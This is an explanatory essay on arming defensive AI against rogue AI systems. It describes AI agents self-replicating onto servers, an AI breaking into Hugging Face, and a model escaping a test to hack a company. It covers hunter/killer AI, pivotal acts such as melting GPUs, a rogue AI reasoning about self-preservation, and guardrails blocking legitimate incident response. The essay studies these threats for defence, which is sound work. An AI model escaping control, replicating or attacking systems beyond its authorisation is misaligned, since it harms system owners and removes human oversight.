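# Can a defensive AI be given harmful capabilities aimed only at hostile systems?

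## What would it mean to arm a defensive AI against hostile systems only?

A defensive AI protects people or computers against attackers, which may include other AI systems. Security teams already use AI to sort alerts and reconstruct break-ins. Some researchers have asked whether a defensive AI should also have harmful capabilities, meaning the ability to disable, damage or destroy another system. An AI attacker can act faster than people can respond and can run in many places at once, which is a reason to want an equally fast defender that can disable it. But a tool that can destroy a hostile system can probably destroy a harmless one too. The natural safeguard is to let the defensive AI use its harmful capabilities only against hostile systems. A hostile system is an AI system, or software it controls, that is causing or attempting serious harm, whether on its own initiative or for a human.

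Suppose an AI agent (a model that takes actions over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser) escapes its operator's control. It rents servers from a cloud company and copies itself onto them. Then it breaks into forty computers at an accounting firm, copies itself there too, and begins stealing from the firm's clients. Because no human controls it, it is a rogue AI as well as a hostile system. The firm asks its defensive AI to remove the intruder.

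Current models can already do the copying. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent setting up a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision, including its weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned). In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instructed several models to break into a practice server and set up a replica there. Excluding runs in which a model refused, the small open model Qwen3.6-27B succeeded 33% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, which installed another model's weights because it has no access to its own, succeeded 81% of the time. In one unattended run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours. Each server had one simple flaw and no defences,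 so these results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against a well-run network.

The rented servers and the office computers pose different cleanup problems. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down an AI is relatively straightforward when it is confined to data centres and much harder once it has spread across personal computers. Ownership is another difficulty. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats rogue replication as a failure of authorisation, in which the copies keep running without anyone's permission and no single party can switch them all off. The accounting firm can do as it likes with its own forty computers but has no such rights over the cloud company's servers.

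### From blocking to breaking

The defensive AI has roughly six kinds of response, which the table sets out from the mildest to the most destructive.

| Response | What the defender does | In the accounting firm's case |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuses traffic from the hostile system | The firm's firewall drops every connection from the rented servers |
| Patch | Repairs the flaw that let the intruder in | The firm updates the faulty program on all its computers |
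| Isolate | Puts a barrier around an infected machine | An office computer keeps running but loses its network connection |
| Cut off | Withdraws passwords, access keys or computing power | The cloud company suspends the account that rents the servers |
| Delete | Stops the hostile program and erases its files | The rogue AI's copy disappears from an office computer |
| Damage | Makes the machine itself unusable | The rented servers will no longer start |

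Most of this is ordinary security work. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues defensive techniques, lists 57 ways of putting up barriers inside a network under *Isolate* and 19 ways of removing an intruder under *Evict*, including locking accounts and revoking credentials. Its entry on deletion, *Object Eviction*, ranges from erasing files to taking down an internet domain. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company patched the flaws that had let the intruder in, revoked the stolen credentials, removed the intruder's foothold and rebuilt the affected machines, all of it on the company's own systems.

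Defenders already let machines take some of these steps. Cloudaware's *RS.MI-01* reproduces the examples attached to a widely used American security standard, which include antivirus software that contains an incident automatically and systems that move an infected computer onto a separate network. The main reason to delegate more is speed. Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a working system offline can still take an hour. An AI-driven intrusion may get from its first foothold to stolen data in minutes. But Roth's remedy, giving attackers less to reach, is at the mild end of the table. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency likewise recommends patching, stronger logins and dividing networks into segments.

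The order in the table is only a rough guide to how much harm a response does. Isolating the one server that runs a hospital's prescriptions could hurt more people than deleting a file from every computer in the accounting firm. Who owns the machine also matters a good deal. The defensive AI needs an administrator's password to delete a program from the firm's own computer, but if the program is on a rented server and the cloud company does not cooperate, the AI has to break in, which requires the skills of an attacker.

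*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a similar scale for much larger emergencies, with three classes of response to an AI that is working against human control. The mildest includes monitoring more closely and isolating particular systems, the next shuts down networks and computing clusters, and the most severe shuts down power and other critical infrastructure. The framework also distinguishes containment, which stops a rogue AI from operating freely, from neutralisation, which eliminates it so that people can safely lift the containment. In the accounting firm, unplugging the forty computers would contain the intruder, but plugging them back in might restart it.

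It is less clear where an AI weapon belongs on this scale. Gruetzemacher lists "countermeasure AI" in the mildest class, beside monitoring, but in a footnote puts the AI tools that other researchers have proposed against a rogue AI in the middle class. The inconsistency is understandable, because a power cut does about the same damage whoever orders it, while the damage from an AI that hunts for targets on other people's machines depends almost entirely on how well it keeps to those targets.

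### Able, disposed, authorised, within reach

The phrase "restricted to hostile targets" can mean four different things when applied to a defensive AI, and people can easily mistake an assurance about one for an assurance about another.

"Against hostile systems only" can describe the AI's ability, meaning that it could not harm a harmless computer even if it tried. This limit is hard to build in because the skill that removes a rogue AI from an office computer would also remove the accounting software. A tool that exploits a weakness found only in the rogue AI's own code would be a partial exception. Evaluators usually measure ability with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the participant must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, or on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks. A high score shows that an agent can attack,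 but not whom it would attack if nobody were directing it.

The second matter is disposition, or what the system tends to do when it has a choice. Air and colleagues likewise distinguish the capability to self-replicate from the propensity to do so, and say that they measured only capability. Developers shape dispositions largely through fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In refusal training, the most familiar use of fine-tuning, the examples teach the model to decline harmful requests. In the replication experiments, GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs and produced a working replica in a third of the other 36. Refusal training had made the model less likely to use the ability but had not removed it.

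Companies often add a misuse classifier, a separate program that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever looks like abuse. These safeguards can also block legitimate work, as Hugging Face found while responding to an attack. Its staff wanted AI help with a log of more than 17,000 events, and they first sent the attacker's commands to leading commercial models. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company then used an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. This distinction would be even harder to make for a defensive AI with harmful capabilities, because its legitimate work would include issuing attack commands as well as studying them.

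An agent's scope is the set of systems and actions that someone with the right to do so has authorised. In Japan, for example, the police and armed forces have had legal power since 1 October 2026 to enter and neutralise hostile servers before an attack does damage, but an independent commission must give final permission, according to The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*. Such a permission binds people who care about the law, but it limits software only if training or a technical barrier enforces it.

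Finally, reach is what the agent can access, given the cables, firewalls and accounts around it. MITRE describes isolation as the creation of logical or physical barriers, and advises that any access granted should carry the least privilege necessary and should expire. Limits on reach are attractive because they constrain even an agent that ignores its instructions, for as long as the barriers hold. They do not always hold. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* discusses one of the 2026 incidents, in which an AI model broke out of a test and hacked another company.

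Suppose an accounting firm authorises its defensive AI to delete software on forty infected computers. The AI has a password that opens all four hundred computers in the building and the skill to wipe them all. The firm may sincerely describe the AI as restricted to hostile targets, but only the AI's own disposition stops it from wiping the other 360. A cautious firm would replace the password with one that opens only the forty. This works inside the building, where somebody can list the infected computers beforehand. It does not work for a tool that has to chase a rogue AI wherever it goes, such as the hunter/killer AI that Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND discusses, because such a tool needs roughly the same reach as the AI it is chasing.

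### The target rule and how it can fail

The target rule is the condition a system must meet before the defensive AI may harm it. In its simplest form, the rule permits harm only to hostile systems.

The words "only if" limit what the AI may attack but do not require it to attack anything. If the AI judges an infected computer harmless, that is a false negative, which lets the attacker continue but does not break the rule. If it deletes a healthy program because it judged the program hostile, that is a false positive, which does break the rule. A defensive AI that never acted would never break the rule, so a claim that a system attacks only hostile targets means little without a figure for how many of the hostile systems it removes.

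The rule also depends on what *x* stands for. An infected office computer holds the rogue AI's files and the firm's payroll on the same disk. The hostile system is the software, so the rule permits deleting the program but forbids wiping the disk. Defenders do wipe whole machines, as Hugging Face did when it rebuilt its own, but Hugging Face owned those machines and had agreed to the loss. On somebody else's computer, the defensive AI would have to target the software much more precisely, or the rule would need to specify how much of the owner's property it may destroy in the process.

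A little notation shows where things can go wrong. Let *H* be the set of systems that really are hostile, *J* the set that the defensive AI judges hostile, *A* the set that it attacks, and *E* the set that has suffered harm by the end. The target rule asks that *E* lie wholly inside *H*. Three conditions together guarantee this:

- *J* ⊆ *H*: everything the AI judges hostile is hostile.
- *A* ⊆ *J*: the AI attacks only what it judges hostile.
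- *E* ⊆ *A*: the harm stays on what the AI attacks.

The three conditions concern judgement, willingness and the spread of effects, and meeting one does not help to meet the others. The chance of breaking the rule is at most the sum of the three separate chances of failure. Suppose, for illustration, that each were 1% for every computer the AI dealt with. The total could then be as high as 3%, and at that rate the firm should expect about one wrongful hit across forty computers. It is much less clear whether anyone can estimate the real chances against an opponent that is trying to cause mistakes. Later sections cover whether defence needs destructive power at all, and then each of the three kinds of failure.

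Judgement can fail because hostile and harmless software often behave alike. A backup program that moves very large files between computers at night looks much like an AI copying its weights. The intruder may also lay false trails, and Hugging Face's analysts had to separate real damage from decoy activity. Governments would face the problem on a larger scale. RAND ran an exercise four times in which participants, playing senior American security officials, responded to a vast cyberattack of unknown origin. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it only in the second turn, about a week later in the game, so anyone who had struck back in the first turn would have been guessing who was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* identifies working this out as a key need.

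A defensive AI may be willing to damage a system that it has correctly judged harmless. Suppose it knows that the firm's backup server is not hostile, but notices that somebody could restore the rogue AI from an old backup. If its training heavily rewarded removing rogue AIs completely, it might delete the backups anyway. Better detection would not prevent this, because the AI classified the server correctly.

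Acting against *x* can also harm others. The cloud company might suspend the rogue AI's account, only to take down the online shop of the real customer who owns it. Or the defensive AI might revoke a stolen password that the payroll system also uses, so that nobody at the firm gets paid. At the top of Gruetzemacher's scale, shutting down critical infrastructure would probably affect billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water. The framework therefore requires extremely high confidence in the diagnosis first, though it does not cover methods of detection and verification. A rogue AI may also have no identifiable location, according to the framework, in which case the disruption might have to be indiscriminate. A target rule could hardly work then, since there would be no particular *x* to aim at.

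## Does defence against a hostile AI require the power to destroy?

If a defensive AI could always win by blocking, patching and isolating, there would be no reason to give it anything more dangerous. Several writers on AI safety doubt that it could. Put together, their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Sooner or later somebody will run a hostile AI capable of catastrophic harm, whatever the law says.
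2. Threats will not reliably restrain it.
3. Protective measures will leave some way through, and the attacker needs only one.
4. To find and stop such an AI, a defender needs roughly the capabilities that the AI itself has.
5. So the defender must be able to disable, damage or destroy other systems.

These writers largely agree that a dangerous AI could appear somewhere despite regulation. Yoshua Bengio gives the usual reasons in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023): some countries may have weak rules, companies and armies may skimp on safety under competitive pressure, and criminals may ignore the rules altogether. The later steps of the argument are more doubtful. The conclusion is also ambiguous, because a defender might have the power to destroy other systems without ever needing to use it.

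### Knowing how to attack

The forum post *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* proposes that an AI can protect humanity indefinitely from misaligned AIs only if it has broadly all their capabilities. Misaligned AIs are those whose goals differ from the ones their developers intended. Given the same resources as the attacker, the defender must be able to do all the damage that the attacker could do. It may need each capability to a higher or lower degree, and may also need others, such as skill at tracking suspects. If the thesis is right, a weak AI cannot protect anyone from a strong one. The post presents the thesis tentatively and says it is probably too strong as stated.

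The post gives three reasons. Attack and defence rely on the same understanding of how computers and networks work. Both involve searching for vulnerabilities, since a defender who waits for the attacker to find them may not survive the first failure. And a lopsided conflict can contain evenly matched fights, as when an army patrol runs into a band of guerrillas and both sides need people who can shoot.

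Only the firefight example shows a need to destroy anything, while the rest show a need for knowledge. At the accounting firm, the defensive AI has to understand how the intruder exploited a faulty program to find the same fault elsewhere, but it can then patch the fault. It has to fight only where the intruder already controls a machine and resists removal.

Knowledge alone is enough to create the danger, though, because an AI that can find every flaw in the firm's network could also exploit them. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) makes the general point in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argues that nobody can build a system that is able to drive red cars but not blue ones. So a very good defensive AI will probably be capable of destruction even if its work never calls for any. Its owners can still decide whether to train it to attack, what to authorise it to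 do and which passwords to give it.

### One way through

Whether a defender can get by without attacking depends largely on the offence-defence balance, or how hard it is to protect something compared with attacking it. The symmetry post describes the attacker's advantage in logical terms. The attacker has to show that at least one vulnerability exists (∃), while the defender has to make sure every possible route is secure (∀).

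Suppose a company has 100 independent ways in, and its defensive AI has a 99% chance of closing each one. The chance that it closes all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A defender that fixes flaws one at a time will therefore usually lose to an attacker that tries them all.

However, the same post points out that general countermeasures can rule out whole categories of attack, so a defender does not have to address each flaw separately. Its example is formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it behaves as specified. If verification eliminated 60 of the company's 100 weak points, the chance that the other 40 all held would be about 67%. Writing such proofs takes very different skills from hacking, so this is an exception to the thesis, although a proof about a program does not stop somebody from stealing a password.

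Outside computing, the balance between attack and defence may be worse for the defender. Bengio points out in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that a rogue AI could choose the method of attack that most favours the attacker. His main example is a biological weapon, which an attacker can develop in secret and release all at once, before the defender has found a cure. Human armies seldom use such weapons, partly because the weapons might infect their own side, but that risk would not deter an AI trying to eliminate humanity.

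This is a serious objection to relying on defence, but a weak argument for an AI that destroys other AIs. Deleting the rogue AI would help only before the pathogen was released, because afterwards people would need vaccines and clean air. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) replies to a scenario in which the world's strongest AI covers forests and fields with factories by 2030. He argues that the second-strongest AI in that world could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by the same date. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* adds that defences which stopped a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) from doing harm would work just as well if a criminal or a hostile government controlled it. An air filter also needs no rule for choosing targets, because it works the same way whoever released the pathogen.

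Steven Byrnes is much more pessimistic in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Byrnes argues that good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones because attack is easier than defence in many cases, people would not trust the good AGIs enough, and the defenders would be short of resources. The defenders would also have to prevent bad AGIs from being created. He doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems.

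In Byrnes's view, that leaves three extreme measures: forcibly preventing the creation of any AGI, building a vast defence system against all AGIs after one has caused a disaster, or relying on a friendly AGI that is not corrigible, meaning that people could not correct it or switch it off. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will take them. Only the friendly AGI would attack hostile systems in particular, since the other two measures would apply to every AGI. But nobody could call it back if it began attacking the wrong systems.

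### Why threats may not work

An easier defence is to deter the attacker. If a human directs the hostile system, the police can threaten that person with prison. It is less clear what anyone could threaten a rogue AI with.

Suppose a rogue AI values a successful takeover at 100, continued existence under human control at 20, and deletion, which follows a failed attack, at zero. It should hold back unless its chance of success exceeds 20%. But if it expects people to delete it anyway, even a 1% chance is worth taking. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* makes this argument about an AI that wants to preserve itself and expects a shutdown. The essay adds that an AI might also attack because it was overconfident or had misunderstood its situation, in which case correct incentives would not help.

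The same inequality shows why bargaining could fail with a very strong AI. As *p* approaches 1, people would have to offer it nearly as much as it could take by force. Bengio says more simply that deals work only when neither side can be confident enough of defeating the other.

AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* argues that, in a society like today's, an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself too. People still run the power stations and chip factories it depends on. That dependence might discourage a rogue AI from exterminating humanity, but it gives the AI little reason not to steal money or sabotage a rival. The dependence would also lessen as robots took over the maintenance.

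So the case against deterrence is fairly strong for an AI that expects deletion and weaker for one with something to lose. A more frightening weapon would not deter an AI that already expects deletion. A promise to preserve it might do more, if the AI believed the promise. A weapon would be useful against such an AI only for physically stopping it.

### RAND's two AI weapons

Vermeer (2025), in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what it would take to physically stop a rogue AI. The paper assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. It leaves out deterrence and covers only technical measures with global reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. Two of these measures are AI tools, by which Vermeer means narrow models with little or no autonomy.

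The cruder tool is "digital vermin", an idea Vermeer credits to his colleague Edward Geist. These self-copying programs would spread to the machines the rogue AI was using and fill them with useless calculations, leaving less computing power for the rogue AI. They would need advanced hacking abilities to get into new machines and stay there. They would also have to modify themselves well enough to compete with the rogue AI, which might otherwise wipe them out. Ideally they would include a kill switch for use after the crisis. Vermeer treats this as optional, because stopping the rogue AI might matter more than cleaning up and because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

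Digital vermin could hardly be restricted to hostile targets. On an infected office computer, they would by design deprive both the intruder and the payroll program of computing resources.

Hunter/killer AI does have a target. It would look for the rogue AI on infected machines and remove it from them. Vermeer lists three minimum requirements:

- It must have the hacking abilities to enter new systems, stay there and run its own programs.
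- It must be able to disrupt, contain or eradicate an opponent that adapts and has significant computing power.
- It must remain under human control or be effectively aligned with humans.

Vermeer assumes that developers could meet the hacking requirement, since the rogue AI would presumably already have the same abilities. But a hunter strong enough to win may be impossible to keep under human control. A hunter without the rogue AI's independence might lose to it. Other AI systems could act as guardrails, but they might restrict the hunter too much for it to compete. If Vermeer is right, the hunter would be closer to Byrnes's friendly AGI that nobody can switch off than to a tool with restricted freedom of action.

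Vermeer also suggests that the hunter AI could have an advantage in computing power. The rogue AI might have to gather its computing power from scattered devices, getting past the defences on each one, while the hunter could have whole data centres to itself. This advantage might make up for the constraints on the hunter, as long as more computing power makes an AI more capable.

The hunter's advantage in computing power is real but probably smaller than it sounds. The rogue AI in the accounting firm's case rents its servers, so it does not have to fight for them. It may not need much hardware to survive either, since a fairly small model copied itself in the replication experiments by Air and colleagues. The hunter also has to find every copy, and a data centre does little to help find an unused copy on a disconnected disk. More computing power should help most when both sides are racing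 to find the same flaws.

The paper's blunter options make hunter/killer AI look better. One is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse burns out electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear states could easily mistake the explosions for a first strike.

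Shutting down the internet would be less violent but might not work either. Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But if those servers were shut down, the rogue AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting cables would slow traffic without stopping it, because there are many alternative routes. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the rogue AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate. Vermeer concludes that the AI tools are more likely to work than these measures but are highly speculative, which makes preventing the crisis all the more important.

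### Pivotal acts

An older debate concerns a more drastic use of force, in which the first group to build a powerful AI uses it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. *Pivotal act*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, defines the term as an act that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, researchers use it for events that settle the outcome in humanity's favour or make a good outcome far more likely. The entry's examples include a limited AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally with only "acceptable amounts of collateral damage".

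Yudkowsky gives the best-known example, "burn all GPUs". GPUs are the chips that developers use to train and run most advanced AI. He says he does not advocate this and it would be needlessly difficult to do safely. He uses it as a mild overestimate of the power an AI would need to prevent others from destroying the world.

He argues that restraint by one group achieves little, because he expects five other developers to become able to destroy the world within about two years of the first. A weak AI might be safe to run but would not stop them, and any AI strong enough to stop them would be dangerous if it malfunctioned. He therefore concludes that no AI weak enough to be safe could perform a pivotal act.

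A wiki entry also titled *Pivotal act* quotes another version of the example, in which somebody builds self-replicating nanosystems (microscopic machines) to "use them (only) to melt all GPUs". The word "only" has to limit the machines to one kind of target, as it does in a target rule. A chip is much easier to recognise than a hostile AI, so the machines would make fewer mistakes in identifying their targets. They would not have to tell hostile systems from harmless ones, but nearly every chip they melted would belong to somebody who was doing no harm.

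Andrew Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, objects to the plan on three main grounds. First, he argues that merely intending to carry it out does damage. A company that planned to destroy its competitors' hardware would alienate other institutions, distrust its own new staff and feel pressure to act before anyone could stop it. It would also frighten its competitors into racing harder. Second, he thinks the danger does not justify the plan, because a company with alarming capabilities could demonstrate them to influential outsiders, who could then help to bring in regulation. Third, he considers it risky in itself to have an AI invade other people's property, since the AI might be deceptive or misaligned in ways that nobody understands.

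Critch agrees that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, in case an AI leaks onto the internet. But he objects to AI companies being the ones who plan to build them. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he imagines an "AI immune system" in which many states and companies each install part of a network of pulse emitters that would shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI.

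Both posts drew critical replies. One commenter doubted that demonstrations would lead to regulation, because governments have not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous even though people understand plagues far better than they understand AI. Another argued that countries would rebuild their chip factories after the GPUs had melted, so the AI would also have to defeat the world's armies. Yudkowsky asked who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. Another commenter asked about the false positive rate, since each false positive would set off a weapon.

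Critch's regulatory alternative would reduce the need for destructive power if governments acted early enough. His proposed immune system would not reduce that need, but it would prevent a single company from holding the power. Unlike Yudkowsky's GPU-burner, it would also need a reliable way to recognise a rogue AI.

### Numbers, access and authority

A defender may have advantages that an attacker lacks, such as greater numbers, and these might make destructive power unnecessary. Some people argue that if everybody had a powerful AI, the good AIs would win because most people are good. Bengio rejects this argument because a well-meaning owner does not guarantee a well-behaved AI, and a minority that strikes first with a well-chosen weapon could still win.

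Bengio nevertheless wants defensive AIs. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, he writes that it is logical to meet a smarter-than-human enemy with smarter-than-human help. He proposes that democracies fund a network of independent non-profit laboratories to develop it. The laboratories would keep their defensive methods secret from the public but share progress with each other, so that a rogue AI from any one lab would face several good AIs of at least equal ability. He also warns that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that these defenders would not go rogue.

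Most of the uses he describes are protective. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he mentions detecting pathogens, strengthening cybersecurity and tracking fraud, but says that the AIs would probably have to be safe and aligned first and does not expect them to be a complete solution. He also calculates the overall risk of catastrophe by multiplying the chance that somebody can build a superhuman AI cheaply, the chance that it then becomes dangerous through malice or accident, and the chance that existing defences fail. Under this formula, even an imperfect defence can be very valuable. With illustrative values of 50% and 75% for the first two factors, raising the chance that defences hold from 20% to 80% would cut the risk from 30% to 7.5%.

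In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio argues that the world should minimise the existence of weapons as well as their use, because rogue AIs could use them for their own ends. He also imagines a military AI that is ordered to destroy an enemy's computers and comes to treat the enemy's people as obstacles. His position is coherent, but a defensive AI would probably have the skills to attack even if nobody had built it as a weapon, so his condition that it be safe first is very important.

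Hunter/killer AI needs advanced hacking abilities mainly because it has no prior access to the computers it must enter. A removal tool that the accounting firm had installed beforehand would not have to break in, although the rogue AI might have disabled it.

Legal authority can do even more where the rogue AI runs in a data centre, because the cloud company can cut it off without any AI attacking anything. Vermeer notes that cutting the power to a data centre or a region would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse if specific targets can be identified. His paper otherwise excludes local measures like this, and anything that requires lengthy negotiation with other countries during the crisis, which is partly why the options it examines are so destructive. He says countries could respond quickly with local and national measures if they had planned and coordinated beforehand.

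Access and authority would not cover a copy on a stranger's laptop, or in a data centre whose government refuses to help. If such a copy was about to do serious harm and blocking its traffic was not enough, somebody would have to break into the machine or damage it. Nobody knows how many copies would be in such places, but it would depend a good deal on how quickly people noticed the escape and whether cloud companies and governments had already agreed what to do.

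## How well have earlier cyberweapons and counter-worms kept to their targets?

Programmers sent software to remove other software long before AI agents existed. Governments have since used programs to destroy equipment, and courts have let police and companies clean up or disconnect other people's machines. Some of these efforts harmed only their targets, while others disconnected millions of bystanders. Almost none of the targets could respond, so the failures are better evidence than the successes about how a fight with a rogue AI would go.

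### Worms sent after worms

In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at the American company BBN, wrote Creeper, an experimental program that moved between computers on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, and printed a message on each one. His colleague Ray Tomlinson later wrote a version that copied itself, which made it a worm, a program that spreads across a network on its own. Tomlinson also wrote Reaper, which moved across the network deleting Creeper. According to SANS Internet Storm Center, Thomas tested the original Creeper on at most 28 computers, with the agreement of all their operators, and it did them no harm. Reaper's task was about as easy as it could be, because Tomlinson had written the self-copying Creeper himself and the computers' owners were cooperating.

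The next case, a counter-worm called Welchia, went much worse. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. Welchia got into computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster's file and tried to install Microsoft's patch, according to IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*. Welchia could find Blaster easily by looking for one file name, but it also entered computers that Blaster had never reached.

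Welchia's spread caused the damage. Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White Worms Don't Work*, blame a faulty routine for finding new machines, which flooded local networks with traffic, whereas Blaster searched slowly. On large networks, too many PCs were also downloading the patch at once, according to Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms*. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that Welchia infected thousands of machines on the US Navy's internal network and that web services for 50,000 PCs came almost to a standstill. The Navy's antivirus software had already kept Blaster out, so Welchia had nothing to remove there. The Navy had also been about to install Microsoft's patch, but was testing it first because earlier patches had caused problems.

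In September Welchia, which had infected hundreds of thousands of computers, reached the US State Department, and the department disconnected the network used by its visa-screening system. Enterprise Systems Journal's *State Department Blames Welchia Virus for Shutdown* (2003) reported that no one in the world could get an American visa for nine hours. IT World Canada quotes a spokeswoman who said that Welchia had never infected the screening system and that the outage was due entirely to the department's precautions.

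Welchia is imperfect evidence against well-meant counter-worms, because its author may not have meant well. It left a back door on the computers it patched, a hidden way for its author to get in again. Weaver and Ellis think the patching was meant to keep rivals out. But its search routine would have flooded the Navy's network whatever the author's motives.

Weaver and Ellis also simulated a malicious worm spreading among 300,000 vulnerable computers, with an equally fast counter-worm released later from a single machine. When the counter-worm started after 0.01% of the computers (30 machines) had been infected, it saved less than 3% of the computers in the median run. When it started at 0.1% or later, it made almost no difference. A rough calculation gives the same answer. If both worms grow at the same rate, the malicious worm keeps its 30-to-1 lead until the vulnerable machines run out,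 so the counter-worm reaches only 1/31 of them, or about 3%.

A counter-worm therefore has to start almost immediately, so people have no time to check whether the threat is real. The best worm detectors of the time raised about one false alarm a day. A defensive AI that has to outrun a rogue AI would face the same choice between acting late and acting on weak evidence, unless it could move much faster than its opponent.

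### Bontchev's objections

Vesselin Bontchev made a broader case against such programs in 1994, in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*. He asked members of an online forum why they disliked the idea of a beneficial virus and sorted their answers into twelve objections. By his count, ten of them apply to a virus that hunts other viruses.

Several of Bontchev's objections to good viruses are now much weaker. Two of them, that people dislike the word "virus" and that amateur virus writers might use good viruses as an excuse, hardly matter for a defensive AI. Bontchev also worried that authors could not correct faulty copies once they had spread, but automatic updates can now reach any copy that stays connected. The wasted disk space and computing time he complained about would be minor for a small program today, but serious for a hunter AI that had to carry its own weights onto every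 machine it searched.

Other objections still apply to any defensive AI that enters other people's computers:

- The author of a self-spreading program cannot predict which machines it will reach, so nobody can test it on all of them.
- Security software may be unable to tell a helpful intruder from a harmful one. Bontchev found that a false alarm costs users as much as a real infection. With AI on both sides the cost could be higher, since a firm's own defensive AI might judge the hunter hostile and fight it.
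- Even a considerate program can do harm. Bontchev imagines one that politely asks permission before it installs itself, and so delays a hospital computer on which a patient's life depends.
- Changing people's data without their permission is unethical and often illegal, even when it helps them.

An attacker might also turn a good virus to bad purposes, a danger that a later section covers.

Perhaps the most awkward objection to a good virus is that an ordinary program can do almost any of the same jobs with less risk. Weaver and Ellis make the same point about patch management. An administrator installs a small program on every machine beforehand and uses it to send out repairs. The repairs reach every machine that has the program and no others, although Weaver and Ellis admit that intruders often disable such tools.

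Bontchev thought a beneficial self-copying program was possible. In his design, the program does nothing until a computer's owner sends out a signed invitation. The program and the computer then prove their identities to each other cryptographically. His best example, now so ordinary that few people would call it a virus, is an antivirus package that copies itself onto each PC that logs in to a company's network.

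The invitation answers most of the objections, but hunter/killer AI could not expect one from an uncooperative government or from a stranger who did not know about the infection. An invitation also does not prevent accidents. In 1982, according to Bontchev, two researchers at Xerox wrote a worm that did useful calculations on idle computers in their own laboratory. Some copies became corrupted while running overnight and crashed machines across the whole network, and the researchers had to stop the experiments.

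### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet, a worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, is the best-known example of a precise cyberweapon. It targeted the centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant with no connection to the internet, so it had to spread from machine to machine until it got inside. On each computer it checked for the plant's particular equipment, including the model of industrial controller, the type of device that set the centrifuges' speed, and the layout of the units. If these did not match, the damaging part of the program stayed encrypted and inactive.

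By September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, roughly 60% of them in Iran. The only known destruction was at Natanz, where the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the worm had broken about 1,000 centrifuges.

Whether Stuxnet kept to its target depends on what counts as harm. If only destruction counts, it kept to its target almost perfectly. But Bontchev argues that most of the harm viruses do is the time and money people spend removing them, and by that measure Stuxnet harmed tens of thousands of computer owners with no connection to uranium enrichment. The target rule would have to define harm before anyone could apply it to a defensive AI that spread widely and destroyed selectively.

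NotPetya had no check to keep it to its intended targets. In June 2017 it entered Ukrainian companies through an update to a popular accounting program, spread through their networks and scrambled their disks beyond recovery. Western governments blame Russian military intelligence. The worm also spread from the Ukrainian offices of many international companies to the rest of their computers. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. Some Russian companies were hit too. American officials put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

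It is unclear how much of this the attackers intended, and they may not have cared. NotPetya is therefore better evidence of what a destructive worm does without a check than of how often a careful check fails.

The law of war forbids inherently indiscriminate weapons. To avoid being one, a cyberweapon has to meet two technical conditions. Its users must be able to aim it at particular targets, and hitting those targets must not seriously harm anyone else. In the notation used earlier, good aim keeps *A* inside *H*, and containment keeps *E* inside *A*.

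Targeting a cyberweapon accurately requires detailed knowledge of the target. A network address may lead the weapon to the right place, but addresses change, so the weapon should also compare the equipment it finds with a description prepared in advance, ideally one that includes serial numbers. A weapon that is out of contact with its operators, as Stuxnet largely was at Natanz, has to gather and check this information itself. Stuxnet's operators released several versions as they learned more about the plant.

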